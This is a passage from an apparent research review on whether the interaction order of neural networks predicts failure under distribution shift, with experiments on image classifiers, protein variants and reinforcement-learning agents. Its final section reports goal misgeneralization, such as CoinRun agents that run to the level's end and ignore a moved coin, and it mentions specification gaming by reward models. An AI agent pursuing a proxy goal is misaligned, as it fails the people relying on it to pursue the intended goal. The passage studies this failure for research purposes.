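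They trained three networks on CIFAR-10 and again on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. The foreign pictures came from four other datasets, including house numbers and textures. An extra term in the loss, much like the one Deng and colleagues used, suppressed Harsanyi interactions that involve either at least 70% of the picture's parts or at most 30%. The table gives the chance, in percent, that a familiar picture scores higher than a foreign one, which would be 50 with guessing.

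| Training data and network | Ordinary training | High orders suppressed | Low orders suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88.5 | 73.1 | 89.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 89.1 | 69.3 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40-2 | 89.0 | 70.2 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.2 | 51.5 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 78.3 | 58.8 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-40-2 | 76.9 | 54.5 | 73.9 |

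Suppressing high-order interactions lowered detection scores by 15 to 27 points, while suppressing low-order ones lowered them by at most 3. Cheng, Jiang and Li conclude that detection relies mainly on high-order interactions. They suggest that a large combination of details is more distinctive than a small patch of blue sky, which can appear in both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. They also found that all four existing detection-improving training methods they examined shifted the networks from low orders towards high ones, although none was designed to do so.

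However, the two penalties are not symmetric. The high-order penalty acts on the difference between the network's outputs for the whole picture and for the picture with 70% visible, while the low-order penalty acts on the difference between its outputs with 30% visible and with nothing visible. Only the high-order penalty directly changes the response to complete pictures, which the detector uses, so this may explain some of the damage. The comparison also covers only detection, and the low-order networks may simply have been worse classifiers.

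Detecting a foreign input is also a different task from predicting correctly on shifted data. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 should reject an image of a house number, because none of the dataset's categories fit it. A classifier trained to recognize waterbirds should still label one correctly when it appears on land.

In the example of the two cancer drugs, the product x₁x₂ is 0 in all three observed conditions and 1 when a culture receives both drugs, so it detects the new combination perfectly. But the data cannot determine its coefficient, so it doesn't help predict survival. The additive model makes a definite prediction, but its output doesn't indicate that the combination is new. An engineer might therefore want a low-order model to make the predictions and a high-order one to detect new combinations.

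### Sensitivity to noise

Several experiments on shifted data measure sensitivity instead of order. Suppose a rule's inputs and output are all +1 or −1. Its average sensitivity is the number of inputs that would change the output if flipped alone, averaged over random settings of the inputs. This equals the total influence, so dividing it by the output's variance gives the Boolean mean dimension.

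A function with low average sensitivity can still have high order, so dividing the sensitivity by the variance can make a large difference. For example, a rule that outputs +1 only when ten inputs all equal +1 has an average sensitivity of about 0.02, because flipping one input rarely changes the answer. But its variance is only about 0.004, so its mean dimension is 5.

For random noise, the order distribution predicts exactly how often a rule's answer will change. Suppose each input keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise takes a random one. A product of k inputs then has a correlation of ρᵏ with its old value. If the rule outputs +1 and −1 equally often, the chance that the noise changes its answer is

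½ (1 − Σ p_k ρᵏ)

where p_k is the share of variance at order k. With ρ = 0.9, this chance is 5% for a rule that copies one input and 33% for a product of ten. The order spread matters too. A rule that outputs either x₁ or x₂, depending on the product of 18 other inputs, has half its variance at order 1 and half at order 19. Its mean dimension is also 10, but its answer changes only 24% of the time. The sum in the formula is the rule's noise stability, which *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) proposes as a better measure of simplicity than average sensitivity.

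In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) extended the measure of sensitivity to real images by adding noise to one patch at a time and recording how often the network's answer changed. On CIFAR-10, the answer changed 37% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 8% for ResNet-18, but only 0.5% and 0.1% for two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. All four networks had similar training accuracy. The transformers were also more accurate on almost all of 14 kinds of image corruption, including blur, noise and bad weather.

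The four networks have different designs, so comparing them cannot show that sensitivity caused this difference. Vasudeva and colleagues therefore trained one of the transformers to be less sensitive, either by adding noisy copies of the pictures to the training set or by penalizing changes in the output when one patch became noisy. Its accuracy on corrupted pictures rose, particularly for noise and blur. This is better evidence that low sensitivity helps, although training on noisy pictures could also improve accuracy on noisy test pictures directly.

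Low sensitivity can also lead a model to a shortcut. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a small attention model to classify sequences of symbols using two cues to the label: a telltale symbol, and which of two groups of common symbols was in the majority. At test time, they replaced the telltale symbol with the one for the opposite label. The model relied on whichever cue gave the less sensitive rule, so its accuracy fell to zero when that cue was the telltale symbol, and it stayed accurate when the cue was the common symbols. A model can follow either rule by adding up one contribution per symbol, so its score can have order one in both cases, and order could not then have predicted which model would fail.

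Transformers can still rely on misleading cues despite their low sensitivity to noise. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) found them as biased towards spurious features as convolutional networks, the older standard design for images.

Another failure occurs when the training inputs are noisy and the test inputs are clean. For example, a safe might need three keys, each turned half the time, and have a sensor that misreads each key a quarter of the time. When the sensor shows all three keys turned, the chance that all three are turned is 0.75³, or 42%. The best prediction from the sensor data is therefore that the safe never opens, a rule with zero sensitivity. If someone repairs the sensor, this rule will be wrong every time all three keys are turned.

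In *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), Peters, Zambianco and colleagues trained transformers on data of this kind, with noisy inputs and labels computed from the clean inputs. The transformers correctly learned several products and majority votes, for which noise weakens the evidence but does not change the best guess. They typically failed on randomly chosen rules that depend on a few inputs. Peters and colleagues also designed a target rule that was almost no better on the noisy data than a much less sensitive rule, and the transformers converged to the less sensitive one. A preference for low sensitivity can therefore protect a model when noise appears after training but harm it when noise disappears.

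### Simplicity in pretrained image models

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, varied the simplicity of larger models and tested them on several real shifts. They took CLIP models, which OpenAI had pretrained to match pictures with captions, made the activation functions smoother, and then trained the models further on CIFAR-10. They measured simplicity as a model's sensitivity to gradual changes across a picture divided by its sensitivity to fine detail.

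The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 model. The last five columns are accuracies in percent. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newer collections of the same kind of picture. The attack is a standard method that makes many small, harmful changes to each picture.

| Smoothing | Simplicity | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Corrupted pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.59 | 96.0 | 90.2 | 86.0 | 79.7 | 41.2 |
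| Slight | 2.01 | 96.2 | 90.9 | 86.0 | 79.5 | 40.7 |
| Medium | 2.24 | 96.4 | 91.4 | 87.7 | 81.3 | 28.1 |
| Strong | 2.39 | 96.7 | 92.3 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 26.6 |

Accuracy rose with simplicity on both newer collections, but also on CIFAR-10. Between no smoothing and strong smoothing, the error fell by 17% on CIFAR-10, 21% on CIFAR-10.1 and 8% on CIFAR-10.2. On average, the error fell about as much on shifted data as on familiar data, so simplicity seems to have predicted little here that CIFAR-10 test accuracy would not.

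On the other tests, simplicity had mixed or harmful effects. Strong smoothing raised accuracy on pictures with altered contrast from 88.9% to 91.4% but lowered it on pictures with shot noise, a grainy distortion, from 38.6% to 26.2%. Simpler models were also much easier to attack, whereas Deng and colleagues had found low-order networks harder to attack.

Chang and colleagues report that more simplicity also helped on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs with a separate test set from new camera sites. Slight smoothing raised ResNet-50's average score by 4.8%, but all the gain came from the familiar sites, where the score rose from 42.5 to 46.2. At the new sites it fell from 27.4 to 27.0. The larger ResNet-101 improved at both kinds of site.

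Simplicity in this sense also differs from low interaction order. For example, a rule that adds the pixels on the white squares of a fine checkerboard and subtracts those on the black squares has order one, even though it responds only to fine detail.

### Proteins with more mutations

Proteins allow a more direct test of new combinations. Researchers can train a model on variants with few mutations, test it on variants with many, and measure the correct answers in the laboratory. This tests whether interactions help to predict unknown variants, whereas the earlier dispute over reference proteins was about how to describe known ones.

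Zhou and McCandlish (2020), in *Minimum epistasis interpolation for sequence-function relationships*, use the data to determine how many interactions between mutations (epistasis) to include. For every pair of mutations and every genetic background, they calculate ε, the amount by which the double mutant differs from the additive prediction. Their method reproduces all the measured variants exactly and fills in the missing ones to minimize the average of ε².

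When each site has two options, this average is proportional to the sum of k(k − 1)/2 times the variance at order k. Single effects are therefore not penalized, while variance has a penalty weight of 1 at order two, 3 at order three and 6 at order four. When only the double mutant is missing, the method gives the additive prediction from the drug example.

The resulting model is nearly additive where measurements are sparse and more complex where they are dense. On a simulated landscape in which function peaks at an intermediate number of mutations, the predictions were essentially additive with 1% of the variants measured and followed the true curve more closely with more data. Zhou and McCandlish also predicted the DNA binding of 1,121 transcription factors, which are proteins that control genes, and their method beat low-order regression models for the vast majority of them. Because such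 a model's complexity varies by region, its mean dimension near the training data may be of little use for judging its predictions far away.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *ECNet is an evolutionary context-integrated deep learning framework for protein engineering*, trained a network on single mutants and tested it on double mutants. The rank correlation between predicted and measured function ranged from 0.73 to 0.94 across six proteins. Data on single mutants contain no direct information about interactions, so they added evolutionary information from related natural proteins, where positions that tend to change together probably interact.

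They also trained the network on single mutants and pairs of neighbouring mutations in an antibiotic-resistance enzyme, then used it to choose 37 variants with two to six mutations. Most of these variants performed better than the natural enzyme, and the best performed about eight times as well.

High correlations alone do not show that the interactions helped. Single amino acids explained most of the variance in the experiments that Park and colleagues reanalysed, so an additive model might have ranked the double mutants nearly as well. preLights, a site that comments on biology preprints, raises the same objection to another method, MULTI-evolve, because its developers did not compare it directly with a simple additive model.

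In *Importance of higher-order epistasis in protein sequence-function relationships*, Sethi and Zhou compared models that allow different maximum orders of interaction. They removed the nonlinear steps from a transformer's hidden layers so that the number of attention layers sets the maximum order. One layer allows interactions up to order two, two layers up to order four, and three layers up to order eight. They fitted these models and an additive one to ten large datasets, each time adding an S-shaped curve to account for the limited range of the measurements.

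On random held-out variants, interactions above order two accounted for between almost none and about 60% of the improvement over the additive model. Their contribution grew with distance from the training data. For the outer shell of the virus AAV2, the additive model's R² fell from about 0.8 on the nearest variants to 0.4 on distant ones. The eighth-order model also became less accurate but remained more accurate than the additive model. Close to the training data, pairwise interactions explained most of its advantage. Beyond an average distance of ten mutations, orders three to eight explained nearly all of it and added 10 to 12 percentage points of explained variance. Higher orders mattered far from the training data in five of the six datasets that Sethi and Zhou analysed this way.

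These results contradict a simple version of the brittleness hypothesis, because the ability to represent high-order interactions helped most on the least familiar variants. The proteins probably contain real interactions of this kind. Sethi and Zhou also tuned each model on separate validation data, which would have helped remove spurious interactions.

With much less data, networks have trouble learning the high orders at all. In *Beyond Tokens*, Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and Yousefi (2026) trained small models on 424 variants of the protein GB1 with at most two mutations and tested them on 8,309 variants with three or four. They then compared the Fourier-Walsh coefficients of each model's predictions with those of the measurements. In the table, 1 means perfect recovery, and a value near 0 is no better than guessing the average. The last column is the R² on the test variants.

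| Model | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Test variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.41 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| Plain network | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| Network with a learned code for each position | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| The same, with a nonlinear step for each position | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| The same code, with pair interactions built in | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

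Recovery was much weaker at orders three and four, as we would expect if training data constrain high-order components less. Some of the recovery at order three may come from simpler variants, because 11 of the 16 variants combined in each coefficient have at most two mutations. Still, every network had a higher average R² on the test variants than the additive model, which captured no pairwise interactions.

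Increasing the plain network's hidden layers from two to four raised its recovery at order three by 0.22 and its R² on the test variants by 0.16. The deeper network also had more parameters, so depth may not be the cause. But in this case, the network that learned more of the true high-order structure also predicted better under shift.

Mean dimension counts all of a model's interactions, while recovery counts only the correct ones. Calculating recovery therefore requires the measured answers for new variants, so recovery can explain a failure afterwards but cannot predict one.

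### Rival predictors

Other predictors are easier to calculate than interaction order. The most obvious is ordinary test accuracy, which already predicts performance well on many shifts. Interaction order would be most valuable where test accuracy fails, as with the tumour slides or with models that have fitted wrong labels.

Another option is to measure how often models agree. If two models disagree on 20% of the shifted inputs, at least one is wrong each time, so their average error is at least 10%. This calculation requires no labels. But high agreement does not guarantee low error, because two models that both judge birds by the background will agree on the wrong label for a waterbird on land. The method also requires examples of the shifted data, so it can be used to monitor a model in use but not to warn of failure before the shift.

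Researchers have also tried to predict generalization from flatness, which means that small changes to a trained network's weights hardly affect its output. When Vasudeva and colleagues trained a transformer to be less sensitive to noisy inputs, it also became flatter. Random changes to the weights altered 40% of its predictions, compared with 53% after ordinary training. Flatness and sensitivity are therefore related, and interaction order may be related to both. If interaction order predicted failure in a study that didn't measure the other two, it would be hard to know which of the three mattered.

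In at least one task, sensitivity, a measure of the learned function, changed well before test accuracy did. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Its training accuracy was soon nearly perfect, but its test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 9,800 and then rose abruptly. Sensitivity had been falling steadily since about epoch 3,000. The test data came from the same distribution as the training data, so the experiment did not involve a distribution shift.

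### Comparing predictors

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) test measures meant to predict ordinary generalization by comparing trained networks in pairs. They check whether the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap between training and test performance. The score is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so it ranges from −1 to 1, and guessing gives 0. They calculate this score separately for networks that differ in only one training setting, such as width or learning rate, and average the results.

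*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that an average can hide systematic failures, so it also examines the worst case. Suppose a measure orders 95% of pairs correctly when the networks differ in width, but only 30% when they differ in depth. Its average of 62.5% looks useful, even though the measure is worse than random guessing for networks of different depth.

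Demyanenko et al. and Hahn et al. reached conflicting results on how mean dimension changes with network size. A study that varied only width or only depth could easily report a strong relationship that does not hold when the other is varied.

### A fair trial

None of the experiments above relates mean dimension to accuracy on shifted data across many models with similar test accuracy. Such an experiment would need about 85 independently trained models to detect a correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, and about 780 to detect a correlation of 0.1.

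Researchers should use several methods to vary the models' interaction order. They could change dropout, SCAN's temperature setting, the maximum order in SIAN and the penalty that Deng and colleagues added to the loss. Each method also changes something else about the model, such as its confidence or size. If order predicted failure only among models made with one method, a side effect of that method would be the likely explanation.

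Next, the researchers should control for test accuracy, either by comparing models within a narrow range of accuracy or by using residuals, as Boglioni and colleagues did. The trial should also include shifts like the tumour slides, where test accuracy leaves much of the variation in out-of-distribution performance unexplained.

The reference distribution, the definition of an input and the choice of output should be the same for every model. The researchers could measure interaction order on realistic data and on shuffled groups of inputs, with an untrained network of each design as a baseline.

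Researchers should also repeat the measurement itself, because its result can change too much between runs to rank similar models. *ORBIT-FMIB* (Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and colleagues, 2026) tracked information about interactions through the layers of ESM-2, a large protein model. In the first run, the final layer retained less of the information about orders three and four than about orders one and two, by 0.107 on a scale where 1 means full retention. A second run with the same code, data and random seeds reduced the difference to 0.017, and another reasonable way of evaluating that run reversed its sign.

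The tests should include shifts on which the two hypotheses make opposite predictions. The table lists some candidate shifts and the models that should fail more often under each if the theory is right.

| Shift | Models expected to fail more often |
|---|---|
| New combinations of inputs, nearly additive target | High-order |
| New combinations, target with an interaction hidden in training | Low-order |
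| Colour cue reverses, digit shape stays reliable | Low-order |
| Memorised watermarks disappear | High-order, if recognising a watermark takes several pixels |
| Random noise on independent inputs | High-order |
| One input leaves its old range | No clear difference |

The researchers should write down these predictions before seeing any results. In their GB1 study, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues similarly fixed the comparisons between network depths in advance, and they trained every version from the same 20 random seeds.

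Finally, the trial should test whether order helps with a shift that wasn't used to fit the predictor. The researchers could fit one model that predicts accuracy on shifted data from test accuracy alone, and another that also uses the mean dimension and order spread. They would leave out one shift at a time and predict the results on it. Adding sensitivity and flatness to both models would show whether order improves the predictions beyond what those measures provide. If the effect of order changes sign from one shift to the next, the model with order may predict less accurately than test accuracy alone. Order could then help only an engineer who knows which kind of shift to expect.

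## Goal misgeneralization in trained agents

The experiments so far mostly tested models that make one prediction per input. An agent makes a series of decisions, and it may make all of them competently even if it has learned the wrong goal. Detecting the wrong goal requires measuring what the agent's actions depend on. Average interaction order often fails to measure this, even in a very small example.

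### The moved coin

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right end. They then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end. In training, going to the right end had earned the same reward as going to the coin.

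An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin, and the trained agent did better than this baseline. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. That figure alone would suggest that it pursued the coin more than half the time, but a baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

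In the coin game, a little variety in training helped a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Another agent needed more variety. It was trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, usually near the upper right corner, and it kept using location as a cue until the cheese's position varied over a fairly large region.

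### Searching for levels that reveal the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why rare training levels on which the proxy goal fails may not be enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. They call a level distinguishing if an agent that pursues the proxy goal can get a return there far below the best possible. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. Real training stops short of the optimum by some small amount ε. If α is no larger than ε, training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy. With α at 1%, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average in training, but it could lose more than 0.5 after deployment if every level is then distinguishing.

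Their remedy is minimax-regret training, which doesn't require the designer to know what the proxy goal is. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. An adversary picks levels where regret is high, and the agent trains on those. An agent that can observe the whole level could in principle have zero regret everywhere. If training brings its worst-case regret down to ε, its regret is at most ε on any mix of levels, including the mix after deployment.

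Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small maze worlds. During training, the cheese was usually in a corner in the first world and on a dish in the second. In the third, the agent collected keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels needed about 10% distinguishing levels in the corner and chest worlds and about 1% in the dish world, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

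In the corner world, every version of regret-based training learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version, which also edited high-regret levels to produce similar ones, succeeded in all three worlds with as few as 0.001%. However, it used the exact best return for each level, which is usually unknown. A practical substitute is the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. This estimate was poor in the chest world because the agent rarely got a high return by chance when chests were scarce, and the most advanced version did worse than ordinary training when it relied on the estimate.

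The method also assumes that the designer can train on distinguishing levels, where two goals require different actions, and that the reward is correct there. It doesn't measure how the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) combines its inputs, but the levels it searches for are also needed to measure what a policy depends on.

### A level with three cells

Suppose an agent and a coin each occupy one of three cells in a row, independently and with equal probability. The action is +1 for right, −1 for left and 0 for staying put. An agent that pursues the coin follows the rule

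action = sign(coin position − agent position)

The average action is 2/3 when the coin is in the right cell, 0 when it is in the middle cell, and −2/3 when it is in the left cell. The coin's single-input component therefore has a variance of 8/27, and the component for the agent's position has the same variance. The total variance is 18/27, which leaves 2/27, or one ninth of the total, for the interaction. The mean order is 1.11.

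The policy "always go right" has no variance, so its mean order is undefined (zero divided by zero). The wrong goal is the simpler function here, as the shortcut hypothesis would suggest, but the mean order gives no number that could serve as a warning. Other policies in the same level have a defined mean order, but it does not reliably indicate whether they pursue the coin. The last column of the table gives the probability that the action changes when the coin's position is resampled at random.

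| Policy | Mean order | Chance that the action changes |
|---|---|---|
| Go towards the coin | 1.11 | 52% |
| Go away from the coin | 1.11 | 52% |
| Always go right | Undefined | 0% |
| Go to the middle cell | 1 | 0% |
| Go right, except go left from the right cell when the coin is in the left cell | 1.5 | 15% |

The last column is close to a total index for one input, the coin's position. A tester can use it to identify the two policies that ignore the coin, which isn't possible with the mean order. To tell whether an agent seeks the coin or avoids it, the tester must also check the direction of the change. Dividing the coin's total index by the policy's variance would be misleading, because the last policy's action varies so little overall that components involving the coin make up 75% of its variance, compared with 56% for the policy that pursues the coin.

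A tester can't measure any of this on the training levels and has to move the coin. If the coin is always in the rightmost cell and the level ends when the agent reaches it, the policies "go towards the coin" and "always go right" both move the agent right from the other two cells. The coin's position never varies, so its index is zero for every policy.

The designer of CoinRun would know to move the coin because it is the intended goal, and would not have to guess that the agent had learned to go right instead. But a designer who can move the coin for a test can usually move it in training too, as with the colour cue in Colored MNIST, so the test is most useful for checking an agent that somebody else has trained.

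### Two goals of the same order

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. If the three-cell level contained a gem and a line, "go to the gem" and "go to the line" would both have a mean order of 1.11. Measuring a separate index for each object's position would distinguish the two behaviors.

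In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a smaller maze to investigate this preference. In one experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. They counted an 80% preference as complete because an agent heading for one object stepped on a second, invisible object about 20% of the time.

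Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many chose the line and others the gem. Computer images store red, green and blue separately, and pure yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the choice of channel is arbitrary. On a black background, about half the agents preferred a red line and half a green one, and this preference explained 56% of the variance in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line.

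A rule that uses the red channel can have the same order as one that uses the green channel, so average order could not have predicted which object an agent would choose. An index for each channel might have predicted this, but it would have to be measured on each agent separately, since retraining with another seed can change which object the agent chooses. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one remained highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

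### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young studied such preferences on a larger scale. They trained 298 agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape in mazes, then trained some of them on a second goal. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 trials per pair. They gave each object a single score, fitted on three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted about 90% of the clear preferences in the rest. This suggests the agents' preferences were fairly consistent, even among objects that never appeared in training.

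Shape influenced these preferences more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. Brown and Young attribute this to a bias of convolutional networks, but the earlier agents used them too, so the type of network can't fully explain the result.

The agents' training history also mattered. Brown and Young model an object's value as the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on a goal raises both values until the object reaches a target value. As a simplified example, suppose all values start at zero, the target is 2, and colour and shape share each increase equally. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If the next goal is a red ring, it starts with a value of 1 because it is red, so training raises red to 1.5 and ring to only 0.5. Cross keeps its value of 1, although the second goal was not a cross.

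The real agents showed all three effects: old preferences persisted, repeated features gained value, and new features gained less value when others already had it. In the full model, some features can also gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. The model has 57 parameters, shared by all the agents.

Their comparison of models comes close to testing interaction order in learned goals. The table gives the average mismatch between predicted and observed choices, where zero is a perfect prediction.

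| Model of an object's value | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.368 |
| Additive, without effects between features | 0.177 |
| The same, with pairwise interactions | 0.161 |
| Full additive model | 0.151 |
| Additive, fitted to each agent's choices | 0.125 |
| Separate value for every object, fitted to each agent's choices | 0.092 |

The last two rows use the choices they are meant to explain, so they are not forecasts, but they indicate how additive the goals were. The additive version improved on guessing by 88% as much as the unrestricted version did. The remaining 12% may reflect real interactions between colour and shape, although some of it could be noise, since the unrestricted version fits 24 values per agent instead of 10.

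An agent that valued only red crosses would have a less additive goal. If its value were 1 for a red cross and 0 for the other 23 objects in the test, interaction would account for 65% of the variance and the mean order would be 1.65. An agent trained with a red cross as the only object has no reason to learn this goal, because valuing red things or crosses in general works just as well. These results fit the shortcut hypothesis, but Brown and Young did not test whether agents with more additive goals misgeneralized more often.

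### Actions, values and rewards

One could measure interaction order for several of an agent's outputs. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes the agent's behaviour (the probability of each action), the outcome (the return it gets) and its prediction of that return. The paper's method divides each of these among the input features, not among interaction orders. But it first estimates the output when only some features are known, and one could calculate interactions from the same estimates.

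The choice of which output to measure matters because an agent's parts can learn different goals. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which predicted future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output on 950 images with and without a coin. The coin made no discernible difference, but being near the end of the level raised the predicted value considerably. They then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to go right. Measuring only the critic would have led to a wrong forecast of the agent's behaviour.

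A reward model learns to score behaviour, and its scores then serve as the reward for training an agent. If the reward model has learned a shortcut, the resulting failure is specification gaming, not goal misgeneralization. The reward model's interaction order might help predict that failure, but it could not be used to tell which goal an agent had learned from a correct reward.

The mean order also depends on how actions are coded as numbers. In the three-cell level, the pursuing policy has a mean order of 1.11 when the output is −1, 0 or +1, and 1.33 when the output is the probability of moving right.

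Pixels are a poor choice of input for this purpose. Moving a coin changes many pixels at once, and replacing them one at a time produces pictures with half a coin or two coins. In a game, the tester can instead measure the effect of the coin's position directly by moving the coin in the simulator and redrawing the picture. This is harder outside a simulator, where the intended goal may not correspond to any single variable the tester can change.

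### How an agent correlates its own inputs

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its inputs can become correlated even if their starting values are independent. In the three-cell level, suppose the agent and the coin start in random cells, and the level ends when they meet. If the agent always moves towards the coin, its position and the coin's position have a correlation of −0.41 over the steps where it has to act.

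*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls the general problem policy confounding. As an agent settles on a way of acting, it sees a narrower range of situations, and some observations start to predict reward only because the agent always acts the same way. The agent can then develop habits that fail when something forces it off its usual path. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes this as a failure of out-of-trajectory generalization, which can occur even if the environment's rules stay the same and the agent only takes a different route through the environment.

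Beechey and Şimşek use the situations an agent normally visits as the reference distribution. This suits their aim of explaining the agent's current behaviour, but it can hide a habit for the same reason that the CoinRun training levels hide the role of the coin. It also gives each agent a different reference distribution, so a tester comparing agents should use the same set of situations for all of them, including some they would not normally reach.

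### Order in existing agents

No published study appears to have tested whether the interaction order of policies or reward models predicts goal misgeneralization. The link is a conjecture, supported mainly by the theory and experiments on classifiers.

The measurements are feasible. Guan, Amoudruz and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence*, calculated single-input and total Sobol indices for policies that adjust a simulation of turbulent flow. The inputs were the strengths of swirling motion at different scales. The largest scales affected the policies most, followed by those near the limit of the simulation's resolution, while the scales in between had little effect. One policy worked in a much more turbulent flow without retraining, but Guan and colleagues used the indices to interpret the policies, not to predict this.

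Sobol indices can also describe how a policy depends on its reward. *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates* (2025) treats uncertain components of the reward as inputs and measures how much each contributes to the variation in a policy's choices. This is more directly related to an agent's goal than interaction order over pixels is, but it does not test whether the agent will pursue the intended goal in a new environment.

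Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, measured Harsanyi interactions in the value network of KataGo, a Go program that has beaten top human players. The value network estimates each side's chance of winning. They masked up to ten stones at a time by removing them from the board, and most of the strong interactions they found were of high order.

They traced much of this to the masking. Real games have similar numbers of black and white stones, but masking can leave many more of one colour, which the network had rarely seen. On such boards, its score levelled off instead of continuing to rise with each extra stone, and the calculation counted this levelling-off as high-order interactions. After they corrected for the imbalance, the high-order interactions became much weaker. An agent's high measured order may therefore reflect how it responds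 to inputs the test creates, and be weak evidence about the goal it pursues.
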